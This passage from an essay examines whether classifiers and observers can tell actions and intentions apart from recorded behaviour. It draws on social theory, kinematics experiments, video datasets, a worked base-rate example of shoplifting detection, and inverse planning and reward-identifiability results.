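Taylor's main objection is that voting, as an institution, requires a distinction between a real choice and a forced one. In a society without that distinction, marking and counting papers would not be voting, just as pushing a piece of wood around a board is not chess without the rules of chess. Taylor also describes the traditional Japanese village, where social life rested on unanimous decisions. Villagers discussed their differences, but they did not see themselves as independent parties who could enter negotiations or break them off. A researcher who coded their meetings for "breaking off negotiations" would be using a category that did not apply there. Taylor calls such meanings inter-subjective because they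 exist in the practice and are not the sum of individual beliefs.

On this view, the pixel values $x$ in a classifier's training data are brute data, but the labels $y$ often aren't. Nobody can dispute that a pixel had the value 212 by interpreting it differently, whereas the person who supplied the label used the distinctions of a particular society. Taylor lists ways a subordinate may behave towards a superior, from deferential through cringing and mildly mocking to downright rude, and these distinctions exist only where there are relations of command. He argues that people can defend an interpretation only by appealing to other interpretations. If two labellers disagree about whether a junior clerk was being respectful or mildly mocking, measuring the clerk's face more finely won't necessarily settle it. A classifier's accuracy on such labels measures how often it agrees with the people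 who supplied them.

He also concedes that once we take an institution for granted, we can easily treat it as brute data that somebody has voted or signed a petition. This is just as relevant, because many classifiers work inside one institution, such as a railway station or a shop, and don't have to explain what a fare is.

### Actions done the same way each time

The sociologist Harry Collins and the philosopher Martin Kusch divided actions into those that machines can copy and those they can't. In *The Shape of Actions* (1998), they call an action mimeomorphic if people try to do it with the same behaviour each time in similar situations, or are content to. One of their examples, described by DevelopSense, is the golf swing, where players want to eliminate variation. All other actions are polimorphic, which means that the right behaviour changes with the social context. For example, whether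 to greet someone with a handshake or a nod depends on the meeting, and a person who used the same hearty phrase every time they passed a colleague in the corridor would soon seem to be making fun of them.

Collins and Kusch hold that machines can mimic only mimeomorphic actions, because these are the only actions that can be reproduced by copying the visible behaviour. They add that some of these are still too physically complicated for machines. Machines can't mimic polimorphic actions, they argue, because one has to understand the society to know what to do next.

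Bread-making is a less obvious case. According to a well-known management theory, a home bread-making machine and its manual contained the unspoken knowledge of a master baker. Collins and Ribeiro (2007), in *The bread-making machine*, tested this by making bread with and without one. Kneading looks mimeomorphic as long as people are happy for dough to be kneaded the same way each time. Choosing a loaf that will please one's guests looks polimorphic, and the machine's owner still has to do it. "Making bread" covers both, so whether a machine can make bread depends on how much of the work the description includes.

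Conversation is a harder test of the claim. What one should write to a bereaved neighbour depends on the neighbour, the death and the customs of the place, so a letter of condolence is polimorphic by definition. Chatbots now write acceptable ones for a wide range of circumstances. Their success does not make condolence mimeomorphic, because the definition depends on what people try to do, not on what machines can do. A better defence of the claim is that these systems draw on an enormous record of what socialised people have written, and that a person usually decides whether to send the letter. That is true, but it replaces the original claim with a weaker one, that machines can produce some polimorphic behaviour if they have enough of a society's output to learn from.

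The division is also about performing actions, and recognising them is a different problem. Write $B(a,c)$ for the set of behaviours that would carry out action $a$ in context $c$. For a mimeomorphic action this set is much the same in every context where the action is possible, and for a polimorphic one it changes. A machine that performs $a$ has to produce some member of $B(a,c)$. A classifier starts from a behaviour $b$ and has to work back to the action. It gets into difficulty when

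$$b \in B(a,c) \cap B(a',c')$$

for two different actions $a$ and $a'$, and nothing in the recording distinguishes the context $c$ from $c'$.

This overlap can occur with either kind of action. People try to sign their names the same way every time, so signing is about as mimeomorphic as an everyday act can be. Yet they may use the same pen movement to sign a petition, a cheque or a fan's programme. Greetings vary enormously, but a greeting is easy to recognise when someone waves at an approaching friend and the friend waves back. We therefore can't tell from Collins and Kusch's division which actions a classifier will get wrong.

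### Making conduct easy to read

Institutions can also change behaviour so that machines can classify it. In a 1994 paper, *Surveillance and Capture*, the computer scientist Philip Agre described how this happens. An organisation that wants computers to track an activity first divides it into standard units and works out how they may be combined. Agre called the result a grammar of action. The organisation then gets people to work in those units and installs equipment that records each one as it happens. A courier who has to scan every parcel at every handover is following such a grammar. Each scan reliably indicates a handover because the company has arranged the work that way, so software doesn't need to interpret how two people pass a box between them.

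Harper, in *The Role of HCI in the Age of AI*, uses the same phrase when discussing interface design. One of his examples is the Kinect, a camera meant to let people control a computer with natural body movements. In practice, users had to do some of the adjusting themselves, moving in peculiar ways so that the system would respond, and sales collapsed once they found out how constraining it was. Harper thinks the designers could have treated these movements as a new grammar and made something enjoyable out of them.

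Ballot papers, numbered auction paddles and ticket gates all make people act in a standard way that is easy to interpret. When everyone has to touch a card to a reader and walk through alone, a second person in the gateway is a good sign of an unpaid fare. At Willesden Green, the system mistook parents with children for fare evaders because the software's rule was stricter than the station's actual practice.

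Standardising an act also settles only what it counts as. A cross in a box is easy to count as a vote, but the count doesn't show whether somebody bribed the voter. A thief touches a stolen travel card to the reader exactly as its owner would. Much of the conduct that interests surveillance operators has no standard form. A fight on a platform can start and develop in any number of ways, without the ring, gloves and bell of a boxing match.

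### The Thick Machine

Munk, Knudsen and Jacomy (2022), in *The Thick Machine*, examined how machine learning performs on something like Ryle's winks. They used the reactions that Facebook introduced in 2016, which let people respond to a post with "love", "haha", "wow", "sad" or "angry". A "haha" may express amusement, sarcasm or desperation, much as a contracted eyelid may be a wink or a parody of one.

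The researchers started with 128 million comments from public Danish pages. They kept cases where the same person had commented on a post and reacted to it, and where post and comment each had at least 50 characters. This left about 700,000 pairs, in which "love" was far more common than any other reaction. They then deleted pairs at random until 35,000 remained for each of the five reactions, or 175,000 in all. Random guessing would therefore be right 20 per cent of the time.

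They then turned each comment into a list of numbers that gave more weight to words that were frequent in the comment and rare elsewhere, ignoring word order. They trained a small neural network on 80 per cent of the data and used it to predict, from the words of each remaining comment, which reaction its writer had chosen.

Its human opponents were researchers from the same laboratory, all trained ethnographers and experienced Facebook users. They made 188 guesses on a home-made arcade machine, which stood on the conference table for five days and showed plain green text on a black screen. The design was meant to deprive them of context, so they couldn't see the writer's name or picture, scroll through the discussion or look up what the writer had said before.

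| | Network | Players |
|---|---|---|
| Right answer, all comments | 51% | 52% |
| Right answer when the reaction was "wow" | 44% | 25% |
| Chose "angry" when it was "sad" | 22% | 22% |
| Chose "angry" when it was "haha" | 15% | 16% |
| Chose "haha" when it was "wow" | 16% | 3% |
| Right when they chose "love" | 54% | 37% |

The abstract gives 51 per cent for both, and the difference hardly matters. With 188 guesses, chance alone could easily move the players' score by seven points in either direction. The rows for single reactions rest on even fewer guesses, perhaps forty each. The network and the players made several similar mistakes, and neither often confused "love" with "angry", but similar rates of confusion don't show that they failed on the same comments. One difference is that the players chose "love" too often, because they knew Facebook, where it was seven to fourteen times as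 common as each of the other reactions. In the set of comments they were given, the researchers had made it no more common than the rest.

Munk and colleagues suggest that the network's failures may help an ethnographer find comments with several layers of meaning. In one, a reader responds to news that the Danish prince is unhappy about his title by offering to swap problems with him. The network predicted "angry", but the reader had chosen "haha", perhaps in scorn. Another commenter, who said they would definitely run through a pile of autumn leaves, also chose "haha", where the network predicted "love". These are good examples, but the researchers discuss only five successes and five failures, drawn at random, and they knew which were which when they judged how ambiguous each one was. A network that ignores word order will also fail on some comments that any reader would find plain. The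 researchers also note that other methods have been good at detecting satire.

The experiment shows less about telling winks from twitches than its design might suggest. The network predicted which button a person had pressed, which is equivalent to predicting the movement of the eyelid. It did not have to classify a "haha" as amused or bitter, and the data did not record what anyone had meant by it, so even a perfect score would not have shown which was meant. Munk and colleagues accept that interpretation remains the ethnographer's work.

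The scores suggest that trained interpreters who had lost the usual context did about as well as a program that weighed words. This gives some support to the claim that a reviewer with the same recording has no more information than the machine, though only for short texts and one small group of players. The network was simple even for 2022, and later language models take account of word order and can read the whole discussion, so the 51 per cent score does not show what a machine can achieve. Some researchers say later models can even produce thick descriptions of their own.

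### What a learner can pick up from a convention

A convention is useful only if the people who share it can detect it. The friend has to recognise the wink, and the auctioneer the bid, usually within a second or two. Children and newcomers learn such codes mostly by being around people who use them. So wherever a practice works, its members must be able to perceive cues that accompany the correct interpretation often enough to guide them. A machine that learns from the same cues could in principle find the same regularities without anyone writing down the rule.

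Geertz is an awkward opponent of this reply because he insisted that culture is public and "does not exist in someone's head". He did attack anthropologists who hoped to write an "ethnographic algorithm", a set of rules that would let an outsider pass for a native, but a neural network doesn't produce rules of that kind. Munk and colleagues compare it with the ethnographer, who also learns through immersion and can't say exactly how a foreign way of life began to make sense. Geertz wanted to understand the natives, not just pass for one. Passing may be enough for a station manager, who would be content with alerts that matched the judgement of an experienced member of staff. Weber's complaint about incomprehensible probabilities is likewise a reason not to treat a classifier's score as an explanation of what someone did, but the score can still be reliable.

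The reply is weaker where members of a community can perceive things that the recording leaves out. At a meeting, people raise their hands after the chair asks for those in favour, but silent video, which Borodin and colleagues used, would not capture the request. Conventions also change. If enough people wink as a joke, a wink becomes a weaker sign of conspiracy, and a system trained on older recordings will be out of date.

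People also differ in whom they want to understand their actions. Voters at a meeting and soldiers on parade act so that anyone present can tell what they are doing. Ryle's winker signals to one friend and hopes that the others in the room won't notice, and a ceiling camera records roughly what those others see. Someone who fakes a wink, or who steals from a shop while posing as a shopper, tries to remove the differences that a machine learning system would need to tell the pretence from the real thing.

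## When the same behaviour has more than one reading

The second step of the argument is that identical behaviour can be different actions. "Identical" has several senses, and one that is enough for a philosopher may be of little use for understanding a classifier.

People often call behaviour the same when it is the same kind of movement. For example, a bidder and a woman with a stiff shoulder both raise an arm. In this sense, the same behaviour can clearly have more than one reading, but this is hardly a problem for a classifier, because one arm may rise faster or higher than the other and a recording may show the difference.

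Two recordings can also match even though the people in them moved differently, for instance if one person waved between two of the frames that the system keeps. The clips might consist of exactly the same numbers or, more realistically, differ only in ways unrelated to the action, such as flicker in the lighting.

In the strictest sense of "the same behaviour", the movement and the scene are both the same, and only what happened beforehand or the convention in force differs. Committee members raise their hands in the same way, in the same room, to vote for a motion and to vote against it. A raised hand counts as a vote against when the chair has just asked for those against.

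Philosophers need only one possible case of this strict kind to show that movement does not determine the action. A classifier's accuracy, however, depends on how often such cases occur. If one pair of clips in a million matched, the classifier would lose almost no accuracy. Even when the movements match exactly, a classifier can still tell the actions apart if the recording includes whatever makes the difference, such as the chair's question.

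### Reaching for a bottle

Someone who raises a hand in the street could be hailing a taxi or swatting a wasp. Cavallo, Koul and colleagues (2016) repeat this well-known example in *Decoding intentions from movement kinematics*. They describe the assumption behind it, that most movements fit many different purposes, as widely held but untested.

There were already reasons to doubt it. *The visible face of intention*, a review of research on grasping, traces the first demonstration that purpose affects reaching to an experiment in which people picked up a disk either to fit it carefully or to throw it. Their hands spent longer slowing down on the way to the disk when they were going to fit it. Later experiments also kept the object and surroundings constant, changed only the purpose, and looked for differences in the movement before the hand touched anything.

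In *What Will I Do Next?*, Zunino, Cavazza and colleagues (2017) turned this into a computer vision test called Intention from Motion. Seventeen volunteers sat at a table and reached for a glass bottle 46 centimetres away to pour water into a small glass, pass the bottle to someone opposite, drink from it, or place it in a box. Each volunteer made 20 reaches for each purpose, and 1,098 remained after the researchers discarded the imprecise ones.

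Nine infrared cameras tracked 20 markers on the volunteer's hand, a method called motion capture. An ordinary video camera filmed from the side and showed only the arm and the bottle, so the glass, the box and the other person were out of view. The researchers removed the sound and cut every clip at the moment of the grasp, leaving about 30 frames in each. They trained a classifier on sixteen volunteers, tested it on the seventeenth, and repeated this until each volunteer had been left out once. They also asked 36 people to watch some of the clips and guess which of two purposes the volunteer had.

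| Purposes to tell apart | Chance | Video | Motion capture | Human viewers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pour or place | 50% | 87.0% | 84.3% | 68% |
| Pour or drink | 50% | 75.7% | 76.5% | 58% |
| Pass or place | 50% | 67.6% | 69.4% | Not tested |
| Pass or drink | 50% | 67.1% | 70.8% | Not tested |
| All four | 25% | 50.6% | 55.1% | Not tested |

Reaches that look alike often differ according to their purpose, and ordinary video preserves most of the difference. The information builds up gradually. From the first 40 per cent of each clip, the video classifier identified which of the four purposes a reach had 32 per cent of the time. It did better than the human viewers, but the comparison favoured it because it had trained on about a thousand labelled reaches, while the viewers had seen eight practice trials.

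The classifier did much better with people whose movements were also in its training data. When Zunino and colleagues divided the clips at random, so that the training data could include other reaches by the same person, accuracy on all four purposes rose from 50.6 to 85.4 per cent. This suggests that people signal their purposes partly through personal habits. *Doing It Your Way*, a study of individual movement styles, likewise found that some styles are harder to read than others. A camera at a station mostly records strangers, so 50.6 per cent is the better guide to how well a classifier could do there.

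The same point probably explains part of a more striking result. Cavallo and colleagues used a very similar set-up, in which 17 volunteers reached for a bottle either to pour or to drink. They measured 16 features, such as the height of the wrist and the gap between finger and thumb, at ten moments in each reach. A statistical model sorted 92.3 per cent of the movements correctly. They tested the model on each movement after fitting it to all the others, which would normally include more reaches by the same person.

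### Whether people can see the difference

A difference that instruments can measure may still be too small for people to notice, and the evidence on this conflicts. Cavallo and colleagues first showed viewers the 100 most typical reaches from half of their collection, and the viewers did somewhat better than chance. A new group watched all 256 reaches from that half and was right 51.9 per cent of the time, no better than guessing. A third group scored 67.7 per cent on 100 clips that the researchers had picked because a model predicted that people would read them correctly. Similarly, viewers in *Action Observation Areas Represent Intentions From Subtle Kinematic Features* were right about 74 per cent of the time, roughly as a model had predicted for those clips.

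Rutkowska, Meyer and Hunnius (2021), in *Adults Do Not Distinguish Action Intentions Based on Movement Kinematics*, showed viewers something closer to what a person sees across a dinner table. In 64 clips, four actors, filmed from the waist up, reached for one of four cups either to drink from it or to move it. Hats hid the actors' eyes so their gaze could not reveal the purpose. Thirty viewers in a laboratory had a median score of 50.8 per cent. The researchers then preregistered a plan and tested fifty more people online, who averaged 46.9 per cent. The online result was about 25 times more likely if viewers were only guessing than if they could do better than chance.

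These findings conflict less than the paper's title suggests, because both teams found that people fail on reaches that were not selected for being easy to read. Rutkowska and colleagues did not measure their actors' movements, so it is unclear whether the viewers missed the differences or the actors' reaches contained too few of them.

Scaliti, Pullar and colleagues (2023), in *Kinematic priming of action predictions*, measured how much information a movement carries about what the person intends to do, and how much of it viewers use. They chose 60 reaches from a large collection, and a model using 64 measurements of each reach could tell pouring from drinking without error. Twenty viewers picked up most of this information. Nearly all of them used the height of the wrist, but only a few used the rotation of the hand, which was also informative. The perfect score is less impressive because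 the reaches were selected, but the study shows that a recording can contain evidence that the people watching it don't use.

These experiments can also show only so much about the second step. Pouring, passing, drinking and placing require different next movements, and the hand seems to prepare for the one that is coming. But voting for a motion requires the same next movement as voting against it, and so does pumping poisoned water whether the man does it for wages or to kill. We therefore have less reason to expect the hand's movement to differ in these cases, though it still might if, say, one of the men were nervous.

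People sometimes have a motive to hide the difference, too. Keck, Sato and Cañal-Bruland (2026), in *Context shapes action understanding in social interactions*, recorded pairs of people playing 300 games of rock-paper-scissors and analysed 76 players. A classifier predicted a player's choice from the up-and-down movement of the wrist 47.6 per cent of the time, where chance is 33.3 per cent. The record of earlier games, which a clip of a single game would leave out, was more useful to the opponent. When that record and the wrist movement suggested different moves, players who followed the record won 60.6 per cent of the games that were not draws, and players who followed the wrist won 42.7 per cent. Keck and colleagues inferred which of the two a player had followed from the player's own move, so they did not measure what anyone had noticed.

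### Accidents on video

Falling over and lying down on purpose can involve similar movements. In *Oops! Predicting Unintentional Action in Video*, Epstein, Chen and Vondrick (2019) collected 20,338 short videos from YouTube compilations of people's mishaps to find out whether a classifier could tell intended actions from accidents outside the laboratory. Paid workers marked the moment things started to go wrong. The median spread between workers was about half a second, so people largely agree on when an action stops being intentional.

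The main task was to sort one-second clips into three classes: intentional, unintentional, and the transition between the two. Guessing at random would score 33.3 per cent. A classifier that used only the amount of motion in each clip scored 44.0 per cent. The best model, pretrained on more than 600,000 labelled videos of other actions, scored 64.0 per cent.

The classes are very unequal in size, however. Duka, Kukleva and Schiele (2022), in *Leveraging Self-Supervised Training for Unintentional Action Recognition*, obtained 18,069 intentional clips, 4,137 transitional ones and 19,679 unintentional ones from the same collection. A program that labelled every clip "unintentional" would therefore be right 47 per cent of the time. Compared with that baseline, knowing the amount of motion improved accuracy very little, and the best model's lead was about 17 points, rather than the 31 it would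 be if the classes were equal.

Epstein and colleagues also sorted 270 videos by the cause of the mishap. Their models did worst when the cause lay in the surroundings, such as ice on the ground, or came from outside, such as a bird swooping in. They also did relatively badly when the person did not know something, such as that fire is hot. They did better when several people were involved, probably because a collision between two people is easy to see.

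Later systems scored higher mainly because they used more of the video. *Self-supervised Learning for Unintentional Action Prediction* (Zatsarynna, Abu Farha and Gall, 2022) gives the example of a skater who jumps, loses balance and falls. Each second of the video looks much like the next, and only the whole sequence shows that the jump failed. Duka and colleagues' system scored 65.5 per cent when it classified each clip alone and 76.9 per cent when it could also use the rest of the video. The added context made it easier to tell apart clips that were nearly indistinguishable on their own.

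Part of that gain comes from how the collection was made. Nearly every video starts with an intended action and ends in a mishap, so a clip's position in the video helps predict its class, and Duka and colleagues built this order into their system. Position would not help with footage from a station camera, where most people never fall over.

*Black Swan* (2024) has since tested vision-language models differently on 1,655 of the same videos, asking them to choose the correct account of what happened from three options. With the crucial moment hidden, GPT-4o, then one of the leading models, was right 65.1 per cent of the time, against 90.0 per cent for people. With the whole video in view, it scored 79.3 per cent and people scored 95.3 per cent. These figures are two years old and a poor guide to current models. But they show that the surrounding footage usually contained enough evidence for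 people to work out the missing event.

### A thousand shoppers

We can calculate how much accuracy a classifier loses to ambiguous behaviour. Suppose 1,000 shoppers put goods into their own bags. Of these, 900 intend to pay, 100 intend to steal, and nobody forgets to pay. The base rate of theft, its share of all the cases the system sees, is 10 per cent.

If all 1,000 recordings are identical, the classifier has to give everyone the same answer. The best answer is "will pay", which is right 90 per cent of the time but finds no thieves.

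Now suppose the recordings contain a cue, such as a look over the shoulder, that 60 per cent of the thieves and 10 per cent of the payers show.

| | Shows the cue | Does not | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will pay | 90 | 810 | 900 |
| Will steal | 60 | 40 | 100 |
| Total | 150 | 850 | 1,000 |

The system flags 150 people, and 60 of them are thieves. The chance of theft rises from 10 to 40 per cent for someone who shows the cue and falls to just under 5 per cent for someone who doesn't, so the cue is informative. Yet a classifier that labels every flagged shopper a thief and everyone else a payer is right about 60 thieves and 810 payers, or 87 per cent of the 1,000 shoppers. A classifier that ignored the cue and labelled everyone a payer would be more accurate, at 90 per cent.

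The general limit follows from the same reasoning. Write $x$ for a recording, $y$ for what the person is really doing, and $f(x)$ for the label that a classifier gives. All cases with the same recording get the same label, so among those cases the classifier is right with probability $P(y = f(x) \mid x)$. It can do no better than choose the most common action for that recording. Averaging over all recordings, weighted by how often each occurs, gives

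$$\text{accuracy} = \sum_x P(x)\, P(y = f(x) \mid x) \;\le\; \sum_x P(x)\, \max_y P(y \mid x).$$

Choosing labels at random doesn't help, because a mixture of answers can't be right more often than the best single answer. Statisticians call the gap between this limit and 100 per cent the Bayes error. More training data can bring a classifier closer to the limit but not past it. The same limit applies to a person who knows only $x$.

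For the shoppers, the most common action is paying, both among those who show the cue and among those who don't. The limit is therefore

$$0.15 \times 0.60 + 0.85 \times \tfrac{810}{850} = 0.09 + 0.81 = 0.90,$$

exactly what it was without the cue. A cue raises the limit only if it changes the best answer for somebody, which here means that more than half of the people who show it must be thieves. This requires

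$$\frac{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{theft})}{P(\text{cue} \mid \text{payment})} > \frac{P(\text{payment})}{P(\text{theft})} = \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9.$$

The look over the shoulder is only six times as common among thieves as among payers. If 5 per cent of payers showed it instead of 10, it would be twelve times as common. The system would then flag 60 thieves and 45 payers, and treating every flag as theft would be 91.5 per cent accurate.

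In the bottle experiments, by contrast, each purpose was about equally common. When Zunino and colleagues tested their classifiers on volunteers left out of the training, the best result for two purposes was 87 per cent, for pouring against placing. Suppose a classifier correctly identified 87 per cent of thieves and 87 per cent of payers. A thief would be only 6.7 times as likely as a payer to be flagged for theft. Among the 1,000 shoppers, the classifier would flag 87 thieves and 117 payers, so most of the people it flagged would be innocent. Its overall accuracy would be 87 per cent, still below the 90 per cent achieved by never flagging anyone.

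Accuracy may be the wrong target. A shop would probably rather check a few honest customers than miss every thief. It can set the threshold $\tau$ for an alert at 0.3 instead of 0.5, so that a 40 per cent chance of theft triggers one. If somebody then looks into the 150 flagged cases, which are 15 per cent of the shoppers, the shop might catch 60 per cent of the thieves.

The limit also depends on what counts as the recording. Extra information can never lower it, since a classifier can ignore that information, and the right information may raise it a great deal. Suppose the shop has a scheme in which members bag their goods as they go and pay at the end, and people join at a desk out of the camera's view. Of the 900 payers, 880 are members, but only 10 of the 100 thieves are. A system with access to the membership records could predict that members will pay and everyone else will steal.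 It would be right about 880 payers and 90 thieves, or 97 per cent of shoppers, even if all 1,000 video clips were identical. A system with only the clips would still be limited to 90 per cent, however much footage it had been trained on.

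## Inferring a person's goal from what they do

A system can learn from records of past thefts that thieves tend to look over their shoulders. People can often work out someone's purpose without such records. Anyone who sees a stranger run down the stairs as a train pulls in will guess that she wants to catch it, because a person who wanted to catch it would run.

Inverse planning turns this reasoning into a calculation. Planning starts with a goal and works out what to do, whereas inverse planning starts with what somebody did and works out the goal. Baker, Saxe and Tenenbaum (2009), in *Action understanding as inverse planning*, proposed that people understand each other in this way, using the rule

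$$P(g \mid b) \propto P(b \mid g)\,P(g).$$

Here $g$ is a goal and $b$ is the person's behaviour, in surroundings the observer knows. $P(g)$ is the prior probability of the goal, before the observer saw the behaviour. $P(b \mid g)$ is the probability that someone with that goal would behave this way. The symbol $\propto$ means "is proportional to". The observer multiplies the two probabilities for each possible goal, then scales the results so that they add up to 1.

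An observer with no record of past cases can still estimate $P(b \mid g)$ from a model of how well people pursue their goals. Baker and colleagues assumed that every step has a cost, such as the distance walked, and that people usually take the step that leads to their goal most cheaply:

$$P(\text{step} \mid g) \propto e^{-\beta\, C_g(\text{step})}.$$

$C_g(\text{step})$ is the total cost of reaching $g$ if the person starts with that step, and $\beta$ measures how reliably they choose the best step. They choose at random when $\beta$ is zero and almost always take the best step when it is high.

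### A walk through two junctions

Suppose a man in a station is heading either for platform 4 or for the café, and that both are equally likely at the start. At the first junction, both lie to the left. He turns left, as he would nine times in ten with either goal. At the second junction, the platform is to the left and the café to the right. He turns left again, which has a probability of 0.9 if he wants the platform and 0.1 if he wants the café. The odds in favour of the platform are now

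$$\frac{0.5}{0.5} \times \frac{0.9}{0.9} \times \frac{0.9}{0.1} = 9,$$

or nine to one, which is a probability of 90 per cent. The first turn contributed nothing, although it was a perfectly sensible turn for a man with a train to catch. A sharper film of the first junction wouldn't have helped either.

The base rate matters here, as it did with the shoppers. If nine in ten people in that corridor go to the café, the same walk leaves the café and the platform equally likely. The inference also depends on how much time a wrong turn wastes. If a wrong turn at the second junction wastes a minute, a $\beta$ of about 2.2 per minute gives the probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1. If it wasted only ten seconds, a man with the same $\beta$ who wanted coffee would turn left about 41 per cent of the time, and a left turn would raise the probability of the platform from 50 to only 59 per cent.

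### The maze experiments

Baker and colleagues tested whether people reason like this by showing them animations of a small circle, described as an intelligent alien, moving through a simple maze. In the first experiment, 16 people saw a maze with a wall and three marked goals. When the animation paused partway along the path, they rated how likely each goal was. In the second, another 16 people saw more of the path and judged which goal the alien had in mind at an earlier point. In the third, 23 people watched up to four complete journeys and predicted which of two routes the alien would take from a new starting place.

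The researchers compared the average ratings with three versions of inverse planning and a crude rule that the alien probably wants whatever it has just moved towards. The table gives the correlation between each model and the ratings, where 1 is a perfect fit.

| Model | Goal now | Goal earlier | Next route |
|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed goal | 0.82 | 0.57 | −0.03 |
| A goal that can change | 0.97 | 0.95 | 0.54 |
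| A goal with a possible stop on the way | 0.93 | 0.58 | 0.96 |
| Last move only | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.54 |

The best version of the formula fits very well each time, but which version is best varies. People seem to consider different kinds of goal in different tasks, and the formula doesn't specify which kinds.

The crude rule did almost as well as the best model in the first experiment, because most paths pointed fairly clearly to one goal. Better evidence for inverse planning comes from a few mazes where the wall had a gap. When the alien walked around the wall, people rated goal A nearly twice as likely as goal B, even at a point where its latest steps suited both equally. An alien that wanted B would have taken the short cut through the gap. The crude rule doesn't account for short cuts not taken, and it rated the two goals about equally likely.

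These correlations measure agreement with people's judgements, not whether those judgements were right. Unlike a camera operator, the participants also knew that the alien was pursuing something and, in the first two experiments, saw every possible goal marked on the screen. Researchers have since extended the method to less clear-cut goals. *Help or Hinder* (Ullman, Baker and colleagues, 2009) applied it to whether one agent is helping or hindering another, and IntentVLM is a recent video model built on the same idea.

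### When the way of planning is unknown

The calculation for the man in the station assumed that he usually takes the better route. Suppose instead that he wants to avoid platform 4 but reliably picks the worst way to do it. His opposite goal reverses the sign of every cost $C_g$, and his bad planning reverses the sign of $\beta$. The two minus signs cancel, so the formula gives each turn the same probability as before, and watching him walk further could not distinguish him from an ordinary passenger.

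Armstrong and Mindermann proved a general version of this in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (2017). They represent a goal as a reward function $R$, which scores every action in every situation. A planner $p$ is whatever turns the goal into behaviour, including all the person's biases and mistakes. The policy $\pi$ is what the person would do in every situation. A planner and a goal fit the person if $p(R) = \pi$.

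For any policy $\pi$ and any goal, some planner produces $\pi$ when given that goal. This is true because one planner produces $\pi$ whatever goal it receives. Armstrong and Mindermann also describe three specific pairs of planner and goal that fit anyone's behaviour.

| Way of planning | Goal |
|---|---|
| Always takes the action with the highest immediate score | One point for each thing the person in fact does, nothing for anything else |
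| Always takes the action with the lowest immediate score | Minus one point for each thing the person in fact does, nothing for anything else |
| Ignores the goal and behaves as the person does | None, since every action scores zero |

The same behaviour could come from someone who is perfectly rational, someone who always acts against their own goals, or someone who wants nothing. Armstrong and Mindermann assume that the observer already knows how the person would act in every situation, including those that never arise, so more footage can't show which of the three the person is.

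A short list of possible goals would help, though somebody has to supply it. If the man in the station could want only the platform or the café, the first junction would be a good test of whether he plans backwards, because a sensible man would turn left there whichever he wanted. An observer who began by giving backwards planning a 50 per cent chance would still be 82 per cent confident after both turns that he wanted the platform.

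### Why the simplest explanation is no better

The pairs in the table look like cheating, and scientists usually dismiss such explanations by preferring simpler ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measured simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description of something. Write $K$ for this length. Any pair that fits will generate the policy if a program applies the planner to the goal, which takes only a few more lines of code. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy itself:

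$$K(\pi) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is a small constant. But a program that already contains the policy can produce the pair with no goal by adding a few lines that amount to "ignore the goal and do this". Hence

$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(\pi) + c,$$

where $p_\pi$ is the planner that ignores goals and 0 is the empty goal. Together these put the pair with no goal within $2c$ of the simplest explanation there is. The other two pairs in the table are nearly as short, for the same reason.

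A sensible account of a person is probably longer. It would have to include, for instance, how far an irrelevant number shifts what people will pay, and why the effect seems stronger for chocolate than for wine. Armstrong and Mindermann argue for this claim at length but offer it as a conjecture, and their result about opposites doesn't depend on it. However short the sensible account is, adding two minus signs gives another that is about as short and has every preference reversed.

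One can avoid this problem by choosing an odd programming language in which the sensible account has a one-character name, but that only moves the assumption about people into the language. Armstrong and Mindermann also considered measures that count a program's running time, and found that similar tricks get around them.

### Charity

Decades earlier, W. V. Quine had described a similar problem about language in *Word and Object* (1960). He imagined a linguist among people whose language is unrelated to any other. They say "gavagai" when a rabbit runs past. The word may mean "rabbit", but it could also mean "undetached part of a rabbit". The linguist can't settle which by pointing, because anyone who points at a rabbit also points at its parts. Quine held that rival translations of a whole language could fit everything its speakers are disposed to say, and that no further fact would make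 one of them correct.

Donald Davidson addressed this problem in 1973 for the interpretation of speech. What people say depends both on what their words mean and on what they believe. If a man utters what seems to be the word for rain while the sun is shining, either the word means something else or he is mistaken. An interpreter can keep any translation by attributing strange enough beliefs to the speaker, just as an observer can keep any hypothesis about a person's goal by assuming a strange enough planner. Davidson's solution was a principle of charity, under which interpreters read people as mostly consistent and mostly right by the interpreters' own standards. A positive $\beta$ plays a similar role in inverse planning, because it assumes that people tend to choose actions that serve their goals.

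Armstrong and Mindermann agree that an observer needs some such assumption. They call it normative, and compare their result to Hume's view that no claim about what ought to be follows from facts alone. Davidson went further and held that charity is required. If we could not read a creature as largely rational, he thought, we would have no reason to say that it had beliefs. By the same reasoning, a man who would do the worst possible thing for a goal in every situation does not have that goal, so reading someone as a backwards planner is not a real alternative to reading him as an ordinary passenger.

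This is a good reply to the mirror image, but it doesn't help when both readings make the person rational. In an example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice is playing poker against Bob. Only one unlikely hand could beat hers, but Bob has been betting with great confidence. She matches his bet. She may want money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may be attracted to Bob, hope to flatter him by losing, and have decided from his manner that he holds the winning hand. Her choice is rational either way. Pumping is likewise rational for Anscombe's man at the pump, whether he wants to earn a wage or poison a household.

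People make mistakes, so the principle of charity can also lead us to assume too often that they are right. Richard Grandy instead proposed a principle of humanity, under which we attribute to others the beliefs and desires we would have in their place. We can then interpret a tourist who follows a misleading sign away from platform 4 as still wanting to reach it.

### What stays uncertain when the planner is known

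Economists and computer scientists mostly assume a planner and ask what behaviour reveals after that. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey both fields. Suppose the observer knows how the person plans, how much they value the future and how the world responds to each action. Behaviour still can't distinguish a reward function $r$ from any other of the form

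$$r'(s,a) = r(s,a) + \gamma \sum_{s'} h(s')\,P(s' \mid s,a) - h(s).$$

Here $s$ is the person's situation, $a$ is what they do, $s'$ is the situation that follows, and $\gamma$ is the weight they give to rewards one step later. The function $h$ can assign any number to each situation. In effect, the person gets a bonus for arriving in a situation and loses it on leaving, so the bonuses cancel out along the way and never change which choice is best. *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) states the same theorem and adds that richer data do not remove the ambiguity.

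A commuter who boards the same train to the office every morning may want to be at the office, or may simply like boarding that train. The formula can turn one of these goals into the other, and both predict the same behaviour as long as the train goes to the office. If the railway diverts the train to the coast, only the commuter who likes boarding it will get on, so a change of surroundings can reveal the goal. Rawat and Rust cite a 2021 proof by Cao and colleagues that watching someone in two sufficiently different environments determines the reward function up to a constant.

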